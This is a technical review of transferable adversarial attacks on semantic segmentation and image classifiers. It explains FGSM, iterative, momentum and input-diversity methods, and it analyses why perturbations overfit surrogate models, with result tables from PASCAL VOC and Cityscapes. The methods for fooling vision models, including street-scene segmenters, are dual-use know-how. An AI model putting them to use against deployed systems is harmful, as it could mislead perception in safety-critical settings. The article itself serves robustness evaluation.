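# Data augmentation and translation-invariant gradients in transferable adversarial attacks on semantic segmentation and other dense prediction tasks

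## Transfer attacks and pixel-wise prediction

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For images, the alteration, or adversarial perturbation, typically adds or subtracts a few grey levels at each pixel, little enough that a person still sees the same picture. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. Semantic segmentation models instead label every pixel, for example as road, pedestrian or sky. Segmentation is a dense prediction task, meaning one that requires an output for each position in the image.

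An attacker who has a model's architecture and parameters can compute how the model's error changes with each pixel value. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this the white-box setting. A transfer attack does not need this access to its target. The attacker computes the perturbation from the gradients of a surrogate model, then feeds the perturbed image to the target model. Transfer is the perturbation's success on the target. Papers also call the surrogate the "source" or "substitute" and the target the "victim" or "black-box model". NIST, however, reserves "black-box" for attacks in which the attacker queries the target and observes its outputs, and it treats transfer separately. The transfer literature mostly uses the term for a target that the attacker never queries.

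Robustness evaluators run transfer attacks even on models they could attack directly, mainly because of gradient masking. Some defences leave a model about as vulnerable as before but make its gradients a poor guide to its vulnerabilities, so white-box attacks fail and the model looks robust. A perturbation computed on another model does not depend on those gradients. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends a transfer test with a surrogate as similar as possible to the defended model, plus a check that the transfer attack succeeds less often than the white-box one. If it succeeds more often, the white-box attack was probably not working properly. Transfer attacks can also save computation. *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that an evaluator can compute perturbations on a small model and use them on one too large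 to attack directly.

Surviving a transfer attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that the attack's success depends heavily on how similar the surrogate and the target are. A model may therefore withstand perturbations from one surrogate and fail against those from another. Better transfer methods matter to evaluators because a weak method makes the target look safer than it is.

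### The objective and the update rules

Let $x$ be the clean image, $y$ its correct label and $J$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. An untargeted attack, one that accepts any wrong answer, looks for

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; J(x^{adv}, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value, so the constraint allows every pixel to change by up to the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ at once. A common choice of $\epsilon$ in segmentation work is 8/255, or eight grey levels on the usual 0–255 scale. In a transfer attack, $J$ is the surrogate's loss, and the attacker hopes that raising it will also raise the target's loss.

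The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves this problem in one step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)).$$

Each entry of the gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value increases. If the loss were linear in the image, the best perturbation within the budget would change every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss, which the sign of the gradient gives. Real networks are not linear over such distances, so FGSM is a weak attack on the model whose gradient it uses.

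The basic iterative method (BIM, also I-FGSM) takes $T$ smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{adv}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon \{ x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y)) \}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping function moves any pixel value outside the budget back to its edge. With $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, the steps cannot add up to more than $\epsilon$, so clipping changes nothing. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same procedure from a random starting point inside the budget. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that PGD does need clipping, because of its random start and unrestricted step size. The two methods are so similar that *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises against counting them as separate tests. Papers on segmentation often call either one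 "PGD".

Momentum changes what goes into the sign function. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running sum of gradients (MI):

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{adv}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\{x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}.$$

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. At 0 the method reduces to BIM, and at 1, the usual default, every earlier gradient counts as much as the newest. The denominator is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all the gradient's entries. Gradients vary in overall size from one iteration to the next, and without this normalisation a single large one could dominate the sum. Suppose the normalised gradient at one pixel is +3, −1, +3, −1 over four iterations, in arbitrary units. BIM moves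 the pixel up, down, up and down, returning it to its starting value. With $\mu = 1$ the running sum is 3, 2, 5, 4, which is always positive, so the pixel moves up four times.

The Nesterov form (NI), which Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, introduced, differs only in where it evaluates the gradient. It first jumps ahead along the accumulated direction,

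$$x^{nes}_t = x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \mu \cdot g_t ,$$

computes the gradient at $x^{nes}_t$ instead of $x^{adv}_t$, and then updates as MI does. The idea is that the gradient at the place where momentum is about to carry the image can correct the course before the step happens.

As written, this formula divides by the L1 norm, which makes the absolute values of the entries sum to one. A colour image of 513 by 513 pixels has 789,507 entries, so their average absolute value is about a millionth. With a step of about one grey level, the look-ahead in NI is then negligible, and NI is practically identical to MI. Dividing by the mean absolute value instead gives entries with an average absolute value of one and a look-ahead comparable to a full step. The choice doesn't affect MI, because the sign function discards a constant factor, but it determines whether NI has any meaningful look-ahead.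 Reproducing NI results therefore requires checking which version the code uses.

Dong and colleagues compared these rules on classifiers, computing perturbations on Inception v3 (the surrogate) and testing them on both that network and its successor, Inception v4 (the target). FGSM fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and the target on 28.2%. The iterative attack's extra optimisation overfitted the perturbations to the surrogate, raising the success rate there to 100.0% but lowering it to 22.8% on the target. MI also reached 100.0% on the surrogate, and it raised the rate on the target to 48.8%. These figures date from 2017, but momentum also improved transfer in a recent study of segmentation models. *SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared MI with PGD in twelve combinations of surrogate, target and dataset, and MI transferred better in all twelve.

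Two further techniques, input diversity (DI) and translation-invariant smoothing (TI), change the gradient term in the same rules. DI computes the gradient on a randomly resized and padded copy of the image, and TI convolves the gradient with a fixed kernel before the update.

### Segmentation models and their loss

For an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels and $N$ possible classes, a segmentation model outputs $N$ scores at every pixel and predicts the class with the highest score. The ground truth is a label map $Y$ with one class per pixel. A 513 by 513 image has 263,169 pixel predictions, and an attacker wants a single perturbation that makes as many of them wrong as possible.

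The iterative attack carries over with a change of loss only. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, use the average over pixels,

$$L(f(x), Y) = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{i=1}^{HW} CE(f(x)_i, Y_i),$$

where $f(x)_i$ is the prediction at pixel $i$ and $CE$ is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so each step of the attack follows a compromise between the directions that would hurt each pixel's prediction most.

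Most segmentation models in the transfer literature are built on a classifier's feature extractor, called the backbone. The backbone is typically VGG (a plain stack of convolutions), ResNet (a deeper stack with connections that skip over layers) or the much smaller MobileNet, and it largely determines the model's size. He and colleagues count 134.5 million parameters for a segmentation model built on VGG16, 23.5 million for one built on ResNet50 and 2.2 million for one built on MobileNet.

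Model families differ in what they add on top of the backbone. The fully convolutional network (FCN) from *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, 2014) replaces the classifier's final layers with convolutions, so the network accepts an image of any size and returns a map of class scores instead of a single label. FCN sharpens this coarse map with finer detail from shallower layers. PSPNet adds pyramid pooling, which averages features over regions of several sizes, up to the whole image, and makes the result available at every position so that the surroundings inform each pixel's label. DeepLab uses dilated (or "atrous") convolution, whose filters sample the feature map at spaced-out points to cover a wider area without adding weights or shrinking the map. Later DeepLab versions run several dilation rates in parallel, and DeepLabv3+ also has a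 decoder that recovers detail near object boundaries.

PSPNet and DeepLabv3 both use dilated convolution and may share the same ResNet50 backbone. Results for transfer "between architectures" therefore mean little without knowing whether the backbone also changed.

Nearly all the measurements come from two datasets. PASCAL VOC 2012 contains everyday photographs with 21 classes, including background, and researchers usually attack its 1,449 validation images. Cityscapes contains street scenes from 50 cities at 1024 by 2048 pixels, with 19 classes such as road, vehicle and pedestrian. Song and colleagues attack its 500 validation images, whereas He and colleagues report using the 1,525 test images, so the two papers may not use the same images.

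### Measuring success

The standard accuracy score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, intersection over union (IoU) compares the set of pixels that the model assigns to the class with the set that truly belongs to it. IoU is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one, and mIoU is the average IoU over the classes.

Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 80 of road and 20 of pedestrian. On the clean image, the model labels 78 road pixels and 16 pedestrian pixels correctly, and mistakes 2 road pixels for pedestrian and 4 pedestrian pixels for road. The IoU is 78/84, or 0.93, for road and 16/22, or 0.73, for pedestrian, which gives an mIoU of 0.83. If an attack makes the model label every pixel as road, the IoU becomes 80/100 for road and 0/20 for pedestrian, and mIoU falls to 0.40. The share of correctly labelled pixels drops only from 94% to 80%.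 Small classes have as much weight as large ones in mIoU, but less in the loss that the attack maximises, which weights every pixel equally.

FCN reached 62.2% on PASCAL VOC in 2014, and DeepLabv3 with a ResNet101 backbone scored 80.55% on clean images in 2021 experiments by Gu and colleagues.

Papers turn mIoU into an attack success rate in two incompatible ways. He and colleagues use the relative loss,

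$$S_r = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{mIoU}_{adv}}{\mathrm{mIoU}_{clean}},$$

while Song and colleagues use the plain difference, $\mathrm{mIoU}_{clean} - \mathrm{mIoU}_{adv}$, in percentage points. Both groups attacked a DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet101 backbone on PASCAL VOC. The first reports a success rate of 66.5% for NI and the second 62.6% for SegTrans, an attack that computes gradients on copies of the image with only some rectangles left visible. Read side by side, the figures put NI ahead. Converted to a common measure, they put it well behind:

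| Attack | Clean mIoU | mIoU under attack | Relative success | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NI, He and colleagues | 77.9 | 26.1 | 66.5% | 51.8 |
| SegTrans, Song and colleagues | 75.6 | 13.0 | 82.8% | 62.6 |
| SegTrans, white-box on FCN with MobileNet, Song and colleagues | 53.0 | 0.6 | 98.9% | 52.4 |

Even after conversion, the first two rows can't be compared fairly because the surrogates differ. The third row shows a flaw in the difference measure. The difference can never exceed the clean mIoU, so an attack that almost completely destroys a mediocre model's performance can score lower than one that partly succeeds against a good model. (The caption for the third row's source results describes the entries as mIoU under attack, but they match the success rates given elsewhere in the same paper.) Gu and colleagues report the mIoU before and after the attack, so readers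 can compute either rate.

A success rate also needs a measure of what the attack spent. The budget caps the change at each pixel but does not fix how much of it an attack uses. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, fills this gap. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the clean and the perturbed image, so a higher PSNR means a fainter perturbation. Under an L-infinity budget no squared difference can exceed $\epsilon^2$, and the mean cannot either. PSNR therefore has a floor of $20 \log_{10}(1/\epsilon)$. At $\epsilon = 8/255$ this is $20 \log_{10}(31.875)$, about 30.1 dB, and an attack reaches it only by moving every pixel value by the full eight levels. (With the rounded budget of 0.03 that Gu and colleagues use, the floor is 30.5 dB.)

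FGSM does almost exactly that by construction, and He and colleagues measured it at 30.11 to 30.18 dB. The small excess over 30.07 dB probably comes from pixels that were already black or white and could not change further. Under the same budget, their ten-step PGD on PASCAL VOC, with a DeepLabv3 on ResNet50 as surrogate, reached 39.70 dB. The root-mean-square change as a fraction of $\epsilon$ is $10^{(30.07 - \mathrm{PSNR})/20}$, which for PGD is about a third, or 2.6 grey levels out of the permitted eight. Steps that reverse direction and cancel, as in the single-pixel example above, would produce this kind of shortfall, and momentum suppresses such reversals. An attack with momentum can therefore transfer better partly because it perturbs the image more at the same nominal $\epsilon$.

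## Why a perturbation overfits the model it was made on

DI, TI and most other methods for improving transfer rest on an analogy with training a model. A training algorithm adjusts parameters to fit a set of examples, and the test is how the result performs on examples outside that set. An attack adjusts the pixel values of a perturbation $\delta$ to fool a set of surrogates $f_1, \dots, f_K$,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} J(f_k(x + \delta), y),$$

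and the test is its effect on a target outside that set. The perturbation plays the part of the parameters, the surrogates that of the training data, and unseen models that of the test data. He and colleagues trace the idea to the paper that introduced MI, and infer that techniques which help a trained model generalise should also help a perturbation transfer.

Usually $K = 1$, so the attack has a single training example and we would expect it to overfit. More surrogates would provide more data, but each one means training and running another network. Augmentation simulates extra surrogates with one network. Let $T$ be a transformation such as a resize. The surrogate's output on the transformed image is $f(T(x + \delta))$, and applying $T$ and then $f$ is itself a model that takes the untransformed image as input. An attack that draws a new $T$ at every iteration therefore works against many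 related models in turn. In the same analogy with training, momentum corresponds to a better optimiser, and using few iterations corresponds to early stopping.

### Where the analogy is loose

The theory of generalisation assumes many training examples, drawn independently from the same distribution as the test examples. A transfer attack has only one or a few surrogate models, chosen for convenience, and nobody has defined a distribution from which the target model is drawn. Success on one target is therefore weak evidence of success on another. Transforming the input in effect creates copies of the surrogate, but this doesn't solve the problem because the copies share all their weights. They add less variety than separate models would, much as crops of one photograph add less than new photographs.

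The surrogate's training also affects transfer, but it has no clear counterpart in the overfitting analogy. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, found that perturbations transfer better between classifiers if the surrogate's training stops early. They attribute this to a less sharply curved loss surface with fewer local maxima. On their account, a perturbation transfers poorly because the attack reaches the wrong local maximum, rather than because it runs for too many iterations.

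The word "overfitting" is also ambiguous. A trained model that does worse on test data than on training data has a generalisation gap. In the sense used here, it overfits only if further training improves its fit to the training data and makes its test results worse. Papers on transfer often conflate the two, but the experiments on segmentation models distinguish between them.

### Early results on segmentation models

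Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced an attack called Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). For each image DAG reshuffles the classes at random, which gives every pixel $n$ with correct class $l_n$ a wrong class $l'_n$ to aim for. It then minimises

$$L = \sum_{n \in A} \left[ f_{l_n}(x, n) - f_{l'_n}(x, n) \right],$$

where $f_c(x, n)$ is the model's raw score for class $c$ at pixel $n$, and $A$ contains only the pixels that the model still labels correctly. Each iteration updates $A$, rescales the gradient step so that its largest entry is half a grey level, and adds it to the image. DAG has no preset budget. As published, it stops when $A$ is empty or after 200 iterations. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) points out that $A$ rarely empties on a dataset like Cityscapes,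 and that the released code stops once 99% of the pixels are wrong.

On an FCN with a VGG backbone, DAG cut mIoU from 65.5% to 4.1%. The same perturbations cut a second FCN-VGG, trained on a somewhat larger set of images, from 67.1% to 16.4%. They had little effect on two models with other architectures. An FCN on AlexNet (an older, shallower classifier) fell from 48.0% to 46.2%, and a DeepLab on ResNet101 from 76.1% to 74.0%. A DeepLab on VGG fell further, from 70.7% to 45.2%. He et al. (2023) also found that DAG transfers well only between models that differ only in their training set.

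However, DAG's perturbations were very faint. The figure Xie and colleagues report for FCN-VGG corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.4 grey levels per colour channel, roughly a sixth of the 2.6 levels calculated above for ten-step PGD. DAG also drops each pixel from its loss as soon as the surrogate misclassifies it, so the loss does not reward building up a margin that might carry over to another model. Its poor transfer between architectures therefore reflects the attack as much as the segmentation models.

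*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) reports the percentage of a model's clean IoU that remains after an attack. An iterative attack with $\epsilon$ fixed at eight grey levels, computed on a ResNet-based DeepLab v2 at full image size, left that network with 15.5% of its clean IoU. The same network kept 89.9% when it processed the perturbed images at three quarters of their size, and 96.9% at half size. Single-scale networks with a different architecture or backbone kept 80% to 86%.

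FGSM was weaker on the surrogate, leaving it with 37.7%, but it left those other networks with only 64% to 67%. This pattern matches what Dong and colleagues saw on classifiers, and it looks like overfitting. But the two attacks differ in more than their number of steps. The iterative attack steered each pixel towards its least likely class, while FGSM was untargeted and, by construction, uses its full perturbation budget.

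Arnab and colleagues attribute the failure across scales to convolutional networks not being scale invariant, meaning that their internal activations change considerably when the input changes size. Shrinking an image also usually blends neighbouring pixels, which would blur a fine-grained perturbation before it reaches the network. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

Arnab and colleagues put random JPEG compression, blurring, colour jitter or greyscale conversion in front of the network. Each transformation made the iterative attack much less effective. Averaging the gradient over ten random draws of the transformation at every step restored most or all of the attack's effectiveness, but the benefit was partly specific to the transformation. Perturbations optimised against JPEG compression or blurring did poorly when the input went through greyscale conversion or colour jitter.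 Those optimised against greyscale conversion transferred best, though the paper leaves the reason open. All these tests used one network with different preprocessing, so they show how augmentation affects transfer between transformations but provide only indirect evidence about transfer between models.

### Transfer plotted against iterations

In 2021 Gu and colleagues tested for overfitting directly. They ran BIM for up to thousands of iterations and recorded the accuracy of the target models during the run. The budget was 0.03 and the step size 0.01, for pixel values between 0 and 1. A pixel value can therefore reach the edge of the budget in three steps, and it can take only seven values, from three steps below the original to three above. Later iterations can only change which pixels go up and which go down, within the same budget.

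In tests on classifiers with 10,000 ImageNet images, the perturbations overfitted every surrogate. Transfer was poor after two iterations because the attack had barely begun. It was best at around 10 to 20 iterations, which most papers use by habit, and was poor again by 100. The decline was mild for VGG, somewhat steeper for GoogLeNet (a classifier whose blocks run several convolutions in parallel) and drastic for ResNet.

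Among the segmentation surrogates, perturbations made on PSPNet with ResNet50 began to overfit after only about 5 iterations, sooner than those made on any classifier. Perturbations made on PSPNet with ResNet101 and DeepLabv3 with ResNet50 behaved similarly. Those made on FCN with VGG16 did not overfit and kept their transferability even after 10,000 iterations.

The best number of iterations depends heavily on the surrogate, and only results on the target show what it is. Gu and colleagues could choose the fifth iteration for their ResNet surrogates because they had access to the targets. An attacker without that access would have to hold back a second surrogate for validation.

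The curves show only accuracy, so part of the decline on ResNet could also come from the perturbation shrinking as later steps cancel earlier ones.

### Two explanations, one of them untested

Gu and colleagues attribute the steep decline to ResNet's skip connections. In each ResNet block, the skip connection carries the input forward unchanged, and the block adds a learned correction to it, called the residual. They argue that with more iterations, the perturbation increasingly exploits these residuals, which differ from what other networks have learned. They cite the ordering of the classifiers and earlier work on skip connections in ResNet classifiers as support.

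That ordering is a correlation across a few architectures, and the curve was not replotted for a network with its skip connections removed. The evidence is weaker still for segmentation, because every VGG surrogate was an FCN and every ResNet surrogate was a PSPNet or a DeepLabv3. The effect of the backbone therefore can't be separated from the effects of dilated convolution and pyramid pooling. Testing a PSPNet on VGG or an FCN on ResNet would have separated them.

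Their second explanation is that the perturbation fits the surrogate sooner in segmentation, where the loss averages over all pixels. They assume, but do not test, that the gradient of this loss describes the surrogate more accurately than the gradient from a single label. Their VGG results fit this explanation poorly, because FCN on VGG uses the same averaged loss and never overfits, while the VGG classifier, with one label per image, does.

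The same analogy can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Each labelled pixel constrains the perturbation, much as a training example constrains a model, and more examples normally reduce overfitting. Gu and colleagues observe that perturbations made on segmentation models form visible patterns, whereas those made on classifiers look random, and they speculate that fooling so many pixels at once requires such patterns. Computing the loss on a random fraction of the pixels, and checking whether the decline on ResNet starts earlier or later, would help settle the question.

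Song and colleagues (2025) also attribute poor transfer to overfitting, which they call "feature fixation". They illustrate it with heat maps of the image regions that most influence each model's prediction, which differ between an FCN surrogate and its targets. The maps show that the models rely on different regions, but not that more iterations make a perturbation depend more on the surrogate's regions. They tested their attack, which includes region masking, with 1 to 50 iterations. Its performance levelled off after 5 and was best at 10. The surrogates included an FCN on ResNet50, the combination missing from Gu's experiments, but because the attack used masking, the result doesn't show how plain BIM would behave.

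Park, Park and Shin (2025), in *FSPGD*, compared several attacks at 20 iterations and a budget of 8/255. With a PSPNet on ResNet50 as surrogate, they measured the following mIoU on PASCAL VOC:

| Attack | Surrogate | PSPNet-ResNet101 | DeepLabv3-ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 78.4 | 82.9 |
| PGD | 7.7 | 54.7 | 59.4 |
| CosPGD | 1.8 | 56.6 | 64.4 |
| RP-PGD | 0.4 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| NI | 7.7 | 33.5 | 38.5 |
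| FSPGD | 3.4 | 22.2 | 16.8 |

CosPGD and RP-PGD are versions of PGD for segmentation. CosPGD fits the surrogate more closely than PGD does, and RP-PGD fits it more closely still. Each transfers less well than the one before, as expected from overfitting. FSPGD pushes the surrogate's intermediate features away from their clean values instead of attacking the predicted labels. It doesn't follow the same pattern, since it beats PGD on the surrogate and on both targets. NI matches PGD on the surrogate and lowers both targets' scores by about 21 points more, though a larger perturbation within the same budget may account for some of that. Whether a close fit to the surrogate hurts transfer therefore depends on what the attack is fitting.

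The PGD row also agrees with Gu's early optimum. PSPNet-ResNet101 keeps an mIoU of 54.7% after 20 iterations in the experiments of Park and colleagues, while the same pairing under an almost identical budget kept 37.1% after 5 iterations in Gu's. Different trained models and step sizes could also produce that gap. Neither 2025 paper uses a VGG surrogate, so neither tests the finding that FCN on VGG does not overfit.

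### Limited transfer without overfitting

A surrogate that does not overfit can still produce perturbations that transfer worse than those from one that does. After 1,000 iterations on FCN-VGG, which did not overfit, the surrogate's mIoU was 0.7%, but the four ResNet-based targets still scored 30% to 41%, compared with 78% to 81% on clean images. DeepLabv3-ResNet50 overfits quickly, but when the attack on it stopped at the fifth iteration, its perturbations lowered the mIoU of the two ResNet101 targets to about 22%.

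Early stopping and similar regularisation prevent transfer from declining late in the attack. FCN-VGG shows no such decline, but Gu and colleagues' joint rescaling, which resizes the image and its label map together, still improved transfer from FCN-VGG to every ResNet target, so augmentation must do more than prevent that decline.

The gap between surrogate and target is a failure to generalise whether or not it widens with time, and data augmentation narrows such gaps in ordinary training too. This supports the analogy but changes the mechanism, because augmentation then helps through the particular variation it adds. A transformation should be useful to the extent that it resembles a real difference between models, so one that only makes the surrogate harder to fit should do little for FCN-VGG.

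Gu and colleagues think the relevant difference is scale, because dilated convolution and pyramid pooling combine scales in different ways. In their measurements, perturbations were very sensitive to scale even within a single network. Perturbations made on FCN-VGG left that network at 1.0% at the original image size, 10.7% at three quarters of that size and 50.7% at half. For PSPNet-ResNet50, the figures were 2.2%, 56.1% and 64.0%.

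Differences between the networks' multi-scale components, however, seem to matter less than differences between their backbones. Those components belong to the head, meaning the layers on top of the backbone. Three papers contain pairs in which only one of the two changes (mIoU on PASCAL VOC, clean → attacked):

| Source of the result | Surrogate | Same backbone, different head | Same head, different backbone |
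|---|---|---|---|
| DAG, Xie and colleagues | FCN-VGG | DeepLab-VGG: 70.7 → 45.2 | FCN-AlexNet: 48.0 → 46.2 |
| BIM, 5 iterations, Gu and colleagues | PSPNet-ResNet50 | DeepLabv3-ResNet50: 78.2 → 6.6 | PSPNet-ResNet101: 79.1 → 37.1 |
| SegTrans, Song and colleagues | FCN-MobileNet | PSPNet-MobileNet: 66.6 → 0.9 | FCN-ResNet50: 58.9 → 20.8 |

In each row, replacing the head protects the target far less than replacing the backbone. This may be partly because models with the same backbone often start from the same pretrained classifier and so share much of their early processing. There is some evidence that this is not a general rule. *TranSegPGD* (2023) shows example images on which PGD perturbations from a PSPNet with a ResNet101 backbone hardly disturbed a DeepLabv3 with the same backbone.

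If the backbone is the larger obstacle to transfer, it also limits how much augmentation can help. Resizing the image changes the scale at which the surrogate processes it but not the weights of the surrogate's backbone, so attacking a ResNet with any number of resized copies is not equivalent to attacking a VGG.

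## Random resizing and padding

Xie, who had also led the work on DAG, developed input diversity (DI) for ImageNet classifiers with Zhang and colleagues in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018). They took the transformation from a defence that randomly resizes and pads every incoming image. The defence works because many perturbations stop fooling a network once the image changes size or position. They reasoned that an attack optimised to survive such changes should depend less on the details of one network.

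Each iteration runs as follows, with the sizes they used for images of 299 by 299 pixels:

1. With probability $p$, transform the current perturbed image as in steps 2 and 3. Otherwise go straight to step 4.
2. Resize the image to a square whose side is a random whole number from 299 to 329 pixels.
3. Place it at a random position on a 330 by 330 canvas and fill the rest with zeros.
4. Feed the result to the surrogate, compute the loss against the original label, and backpropagate to the pixels of the 299 by 299 image.
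5. Move that image one signed step and clip it to the budget.

Writing $T_t$ for the transformation drawn at iteration $t$ (no change at all, with probability $1-p$), the update is

$$x^{adv}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\{x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(T_t(x^{adv}_t), y))\}.$$

Step 4 is possible because resizing by interpolation and padding with zeros are both linear. Every pixel of the canvas is either a constant or a weighted sum of original pixels, so $T_t(x) = A_t x$ for some matrix $A_t$, and the chain rule gives

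$$\nabla_x J(A_t x, y) = A_t^\top \, \nabla_z J(z, y) \big|_{z = A_t x}.$$

The transpose $A_t^\top$ maps each gradient entry on the canvas back to the original pixels that contributed to it and discards the entries on the padded border. The adversarial image therefore keeps its original size and has no padding. The label $y$ stays fixed throughout. This works for classification because slight resizing doesn't change the class of an image, but in segmentation a fixed label map would no longer line up with the transformed image.

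The transformation enlarges the image by at most 10% but allows more than 10,000 combinations of size and position. An attack with about 19 iterations and $p = 0.5$ uses nine or ten of them.

### What the probability controls

At $p = 0$ the method is plain BIM. At $p = 1$ the surrogate never processes the untransformed image, so the attack no longer optimises directly for the case that white-box success measures. Xie and colleagues used $p = 0.5$ for their main experiments, on 5,000 images that all the tested networks classified correctly, with a budget of 15 grey levels. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the success rates were:

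| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM ($p = 0$) | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% |
| DI ($p = 0.5$) | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% |
| MI ($p = 0$) | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% |
| MI with DI ($p = 0.5$) | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% |

DI more than doubled transfer without lowering success on the surrogate, but it did lower surrogate success when the attack had to fool several surrogates at once. With six networks as surrogates and Inception v3 held out, DI without momentum lowered success on the surrogates from 96.6% to 88.9% and raised it on the held-out network from 43.7% to 69.9%.

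Xie and colleagues then varied $p$ from 0 to 1 in this six-surrogate setting. As $p$ increased, transfer rose and white-box success fell, but even a small $p$ improved transfer considerably while reducing white-box success only slightly. They plotted these results but did not tabulate them, so the exact trade-off at $p = 1$ is hard to quote. They advise using $p = 1$ against a network unlike any known one, and a moderate value if the attack must also succeed on the surrogates.

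They also tried rotation and flipping, and report in a footnote that resizing with padding transferred best. They give no figures, so the size of its advantage is unknown.

DI kept improving with more iterations, at least from 15 to 31, whereas Gu and colleagues found that plain BIM on classifiers usually peaks at 10 to 20. This looks like reduced overfitting, but with a step of one grey level and a budget of 15, extra iterations also let the attack use more of its budget. The evidence that DI does not depend on one update rule is stronger. Transfer from ResNet-152 to Inception v3 rose from 11.4% to 33.0% when DI was added to Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a small perturbation instead of taking signed steps.

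In a test on defences from a 2017 competition, DI raised attack success by 22.8 percentage points against the defence that resizes and pads at random. It also raised success by 17.1 points against a defence that combines JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming, and by 8.7 points against one that removes noise with a neural network. The gain was largest where the defence matched the attack's own transformation, much as Arnab and colleagues had found on a segmentation model.

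### One sample from an average

DI is closely related to expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018) to make perturbations that keep working when the image changes. EOT maximises the average loss over a distribution of transformations. Since that distribution does not depend on the image, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

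$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_T[J(T(x), y)] = \mathbb{E}_T[\nabla_x J(T(x), y)].$$

EOT estimates the right-hand side from several sampled transformations at every step. DI uses one sample. Counting the untransformed case, the average that DI samples from is

$$(1-p)\,\nabla_x J(x, y) + p\,\mathbb{E}_T[\nabla_x J(T(x), y)],$$

so $p$ sets how much weight the transformed images receive.

Xie and colleagues list three ways their attack differs from EOT: it targets unseen models, aims to reduce overfitting, and does not compute an expectation at each step. The first two are differences in purpose, while the third affects only how accurately the attack estimates the gradient.

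The gradient from a single random transformation is an unbiased estimate of the average gradient, but taking its sign introduces bias. Suppose the gradient at one pixel is +9 under a quarter of the transformations and −1 under the rest. The average is +1.5, so EOT moves the pixel up, while DI without momentum moves it down in three iterations out of four. Momentum largely corrects this because the running sum combines gradients from successive transformations before the sign is taken. With $\mu = 1$, ten iterations of MI with DI approximate an average over ten draws, although each draw applies to a slightly different image.

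DI and MI may therefore be less separate than Xie and colleagues suggest in calling them completely different ways to reduce overfitting. The measured gains neither confirm nor refute this. When attacks transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4, DI and MI add 20.7 and 21.8 points separately and 49.1 together, which is more than the sum of their separate gains. From ResNet-152 to Inception v3, they add 33.0 and 29.3 separately and 58.1 together, which is less than the sum.

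### The transformed surrogate as a new model

Lin and colleagues call the use of transformed copies "model augmentation". Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, describe the transformed surrogates $f \circ T_1, \dots, f \circ T_N$ as an implicit ensemble. The argument that such an ensemble improves transfer has three premises:

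1. The transformation leaves the surrogate's loss on clean images nearly unchanged, so $f \circ T$ is still a competent classifier.
2. $f \circ T$ differs from $f$ in some of the ways that independently trained networks do.
3. A perturbation that fools many such variants is more likely to fool an unseen network.

Loss preservation is easy to check by running the surrogate on transformed clean images. If the loss jumps, the premise is false for that transformation. If transfer improves anyway, the premise was unnecessary. Zou, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs, Diversity-Ensemble and Region Fitting*, provide indirect evidence. They removed $p$, enlarged the canvas to as much as 500 pixels and shrank the result back to 299, so the picture could shrink to 60% of its original size inside a border. As the canvas grew,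 transfer to six other networks fell, with or without momentum. This fits the premise, although they did not measure the loss on clean images. When they also smoothed the gradient with TI, transfer rose over most of the same range. The useful amount of distortion therefore depends on how the attack processes the gradient afterwards, which loss preservation alone does not explain.

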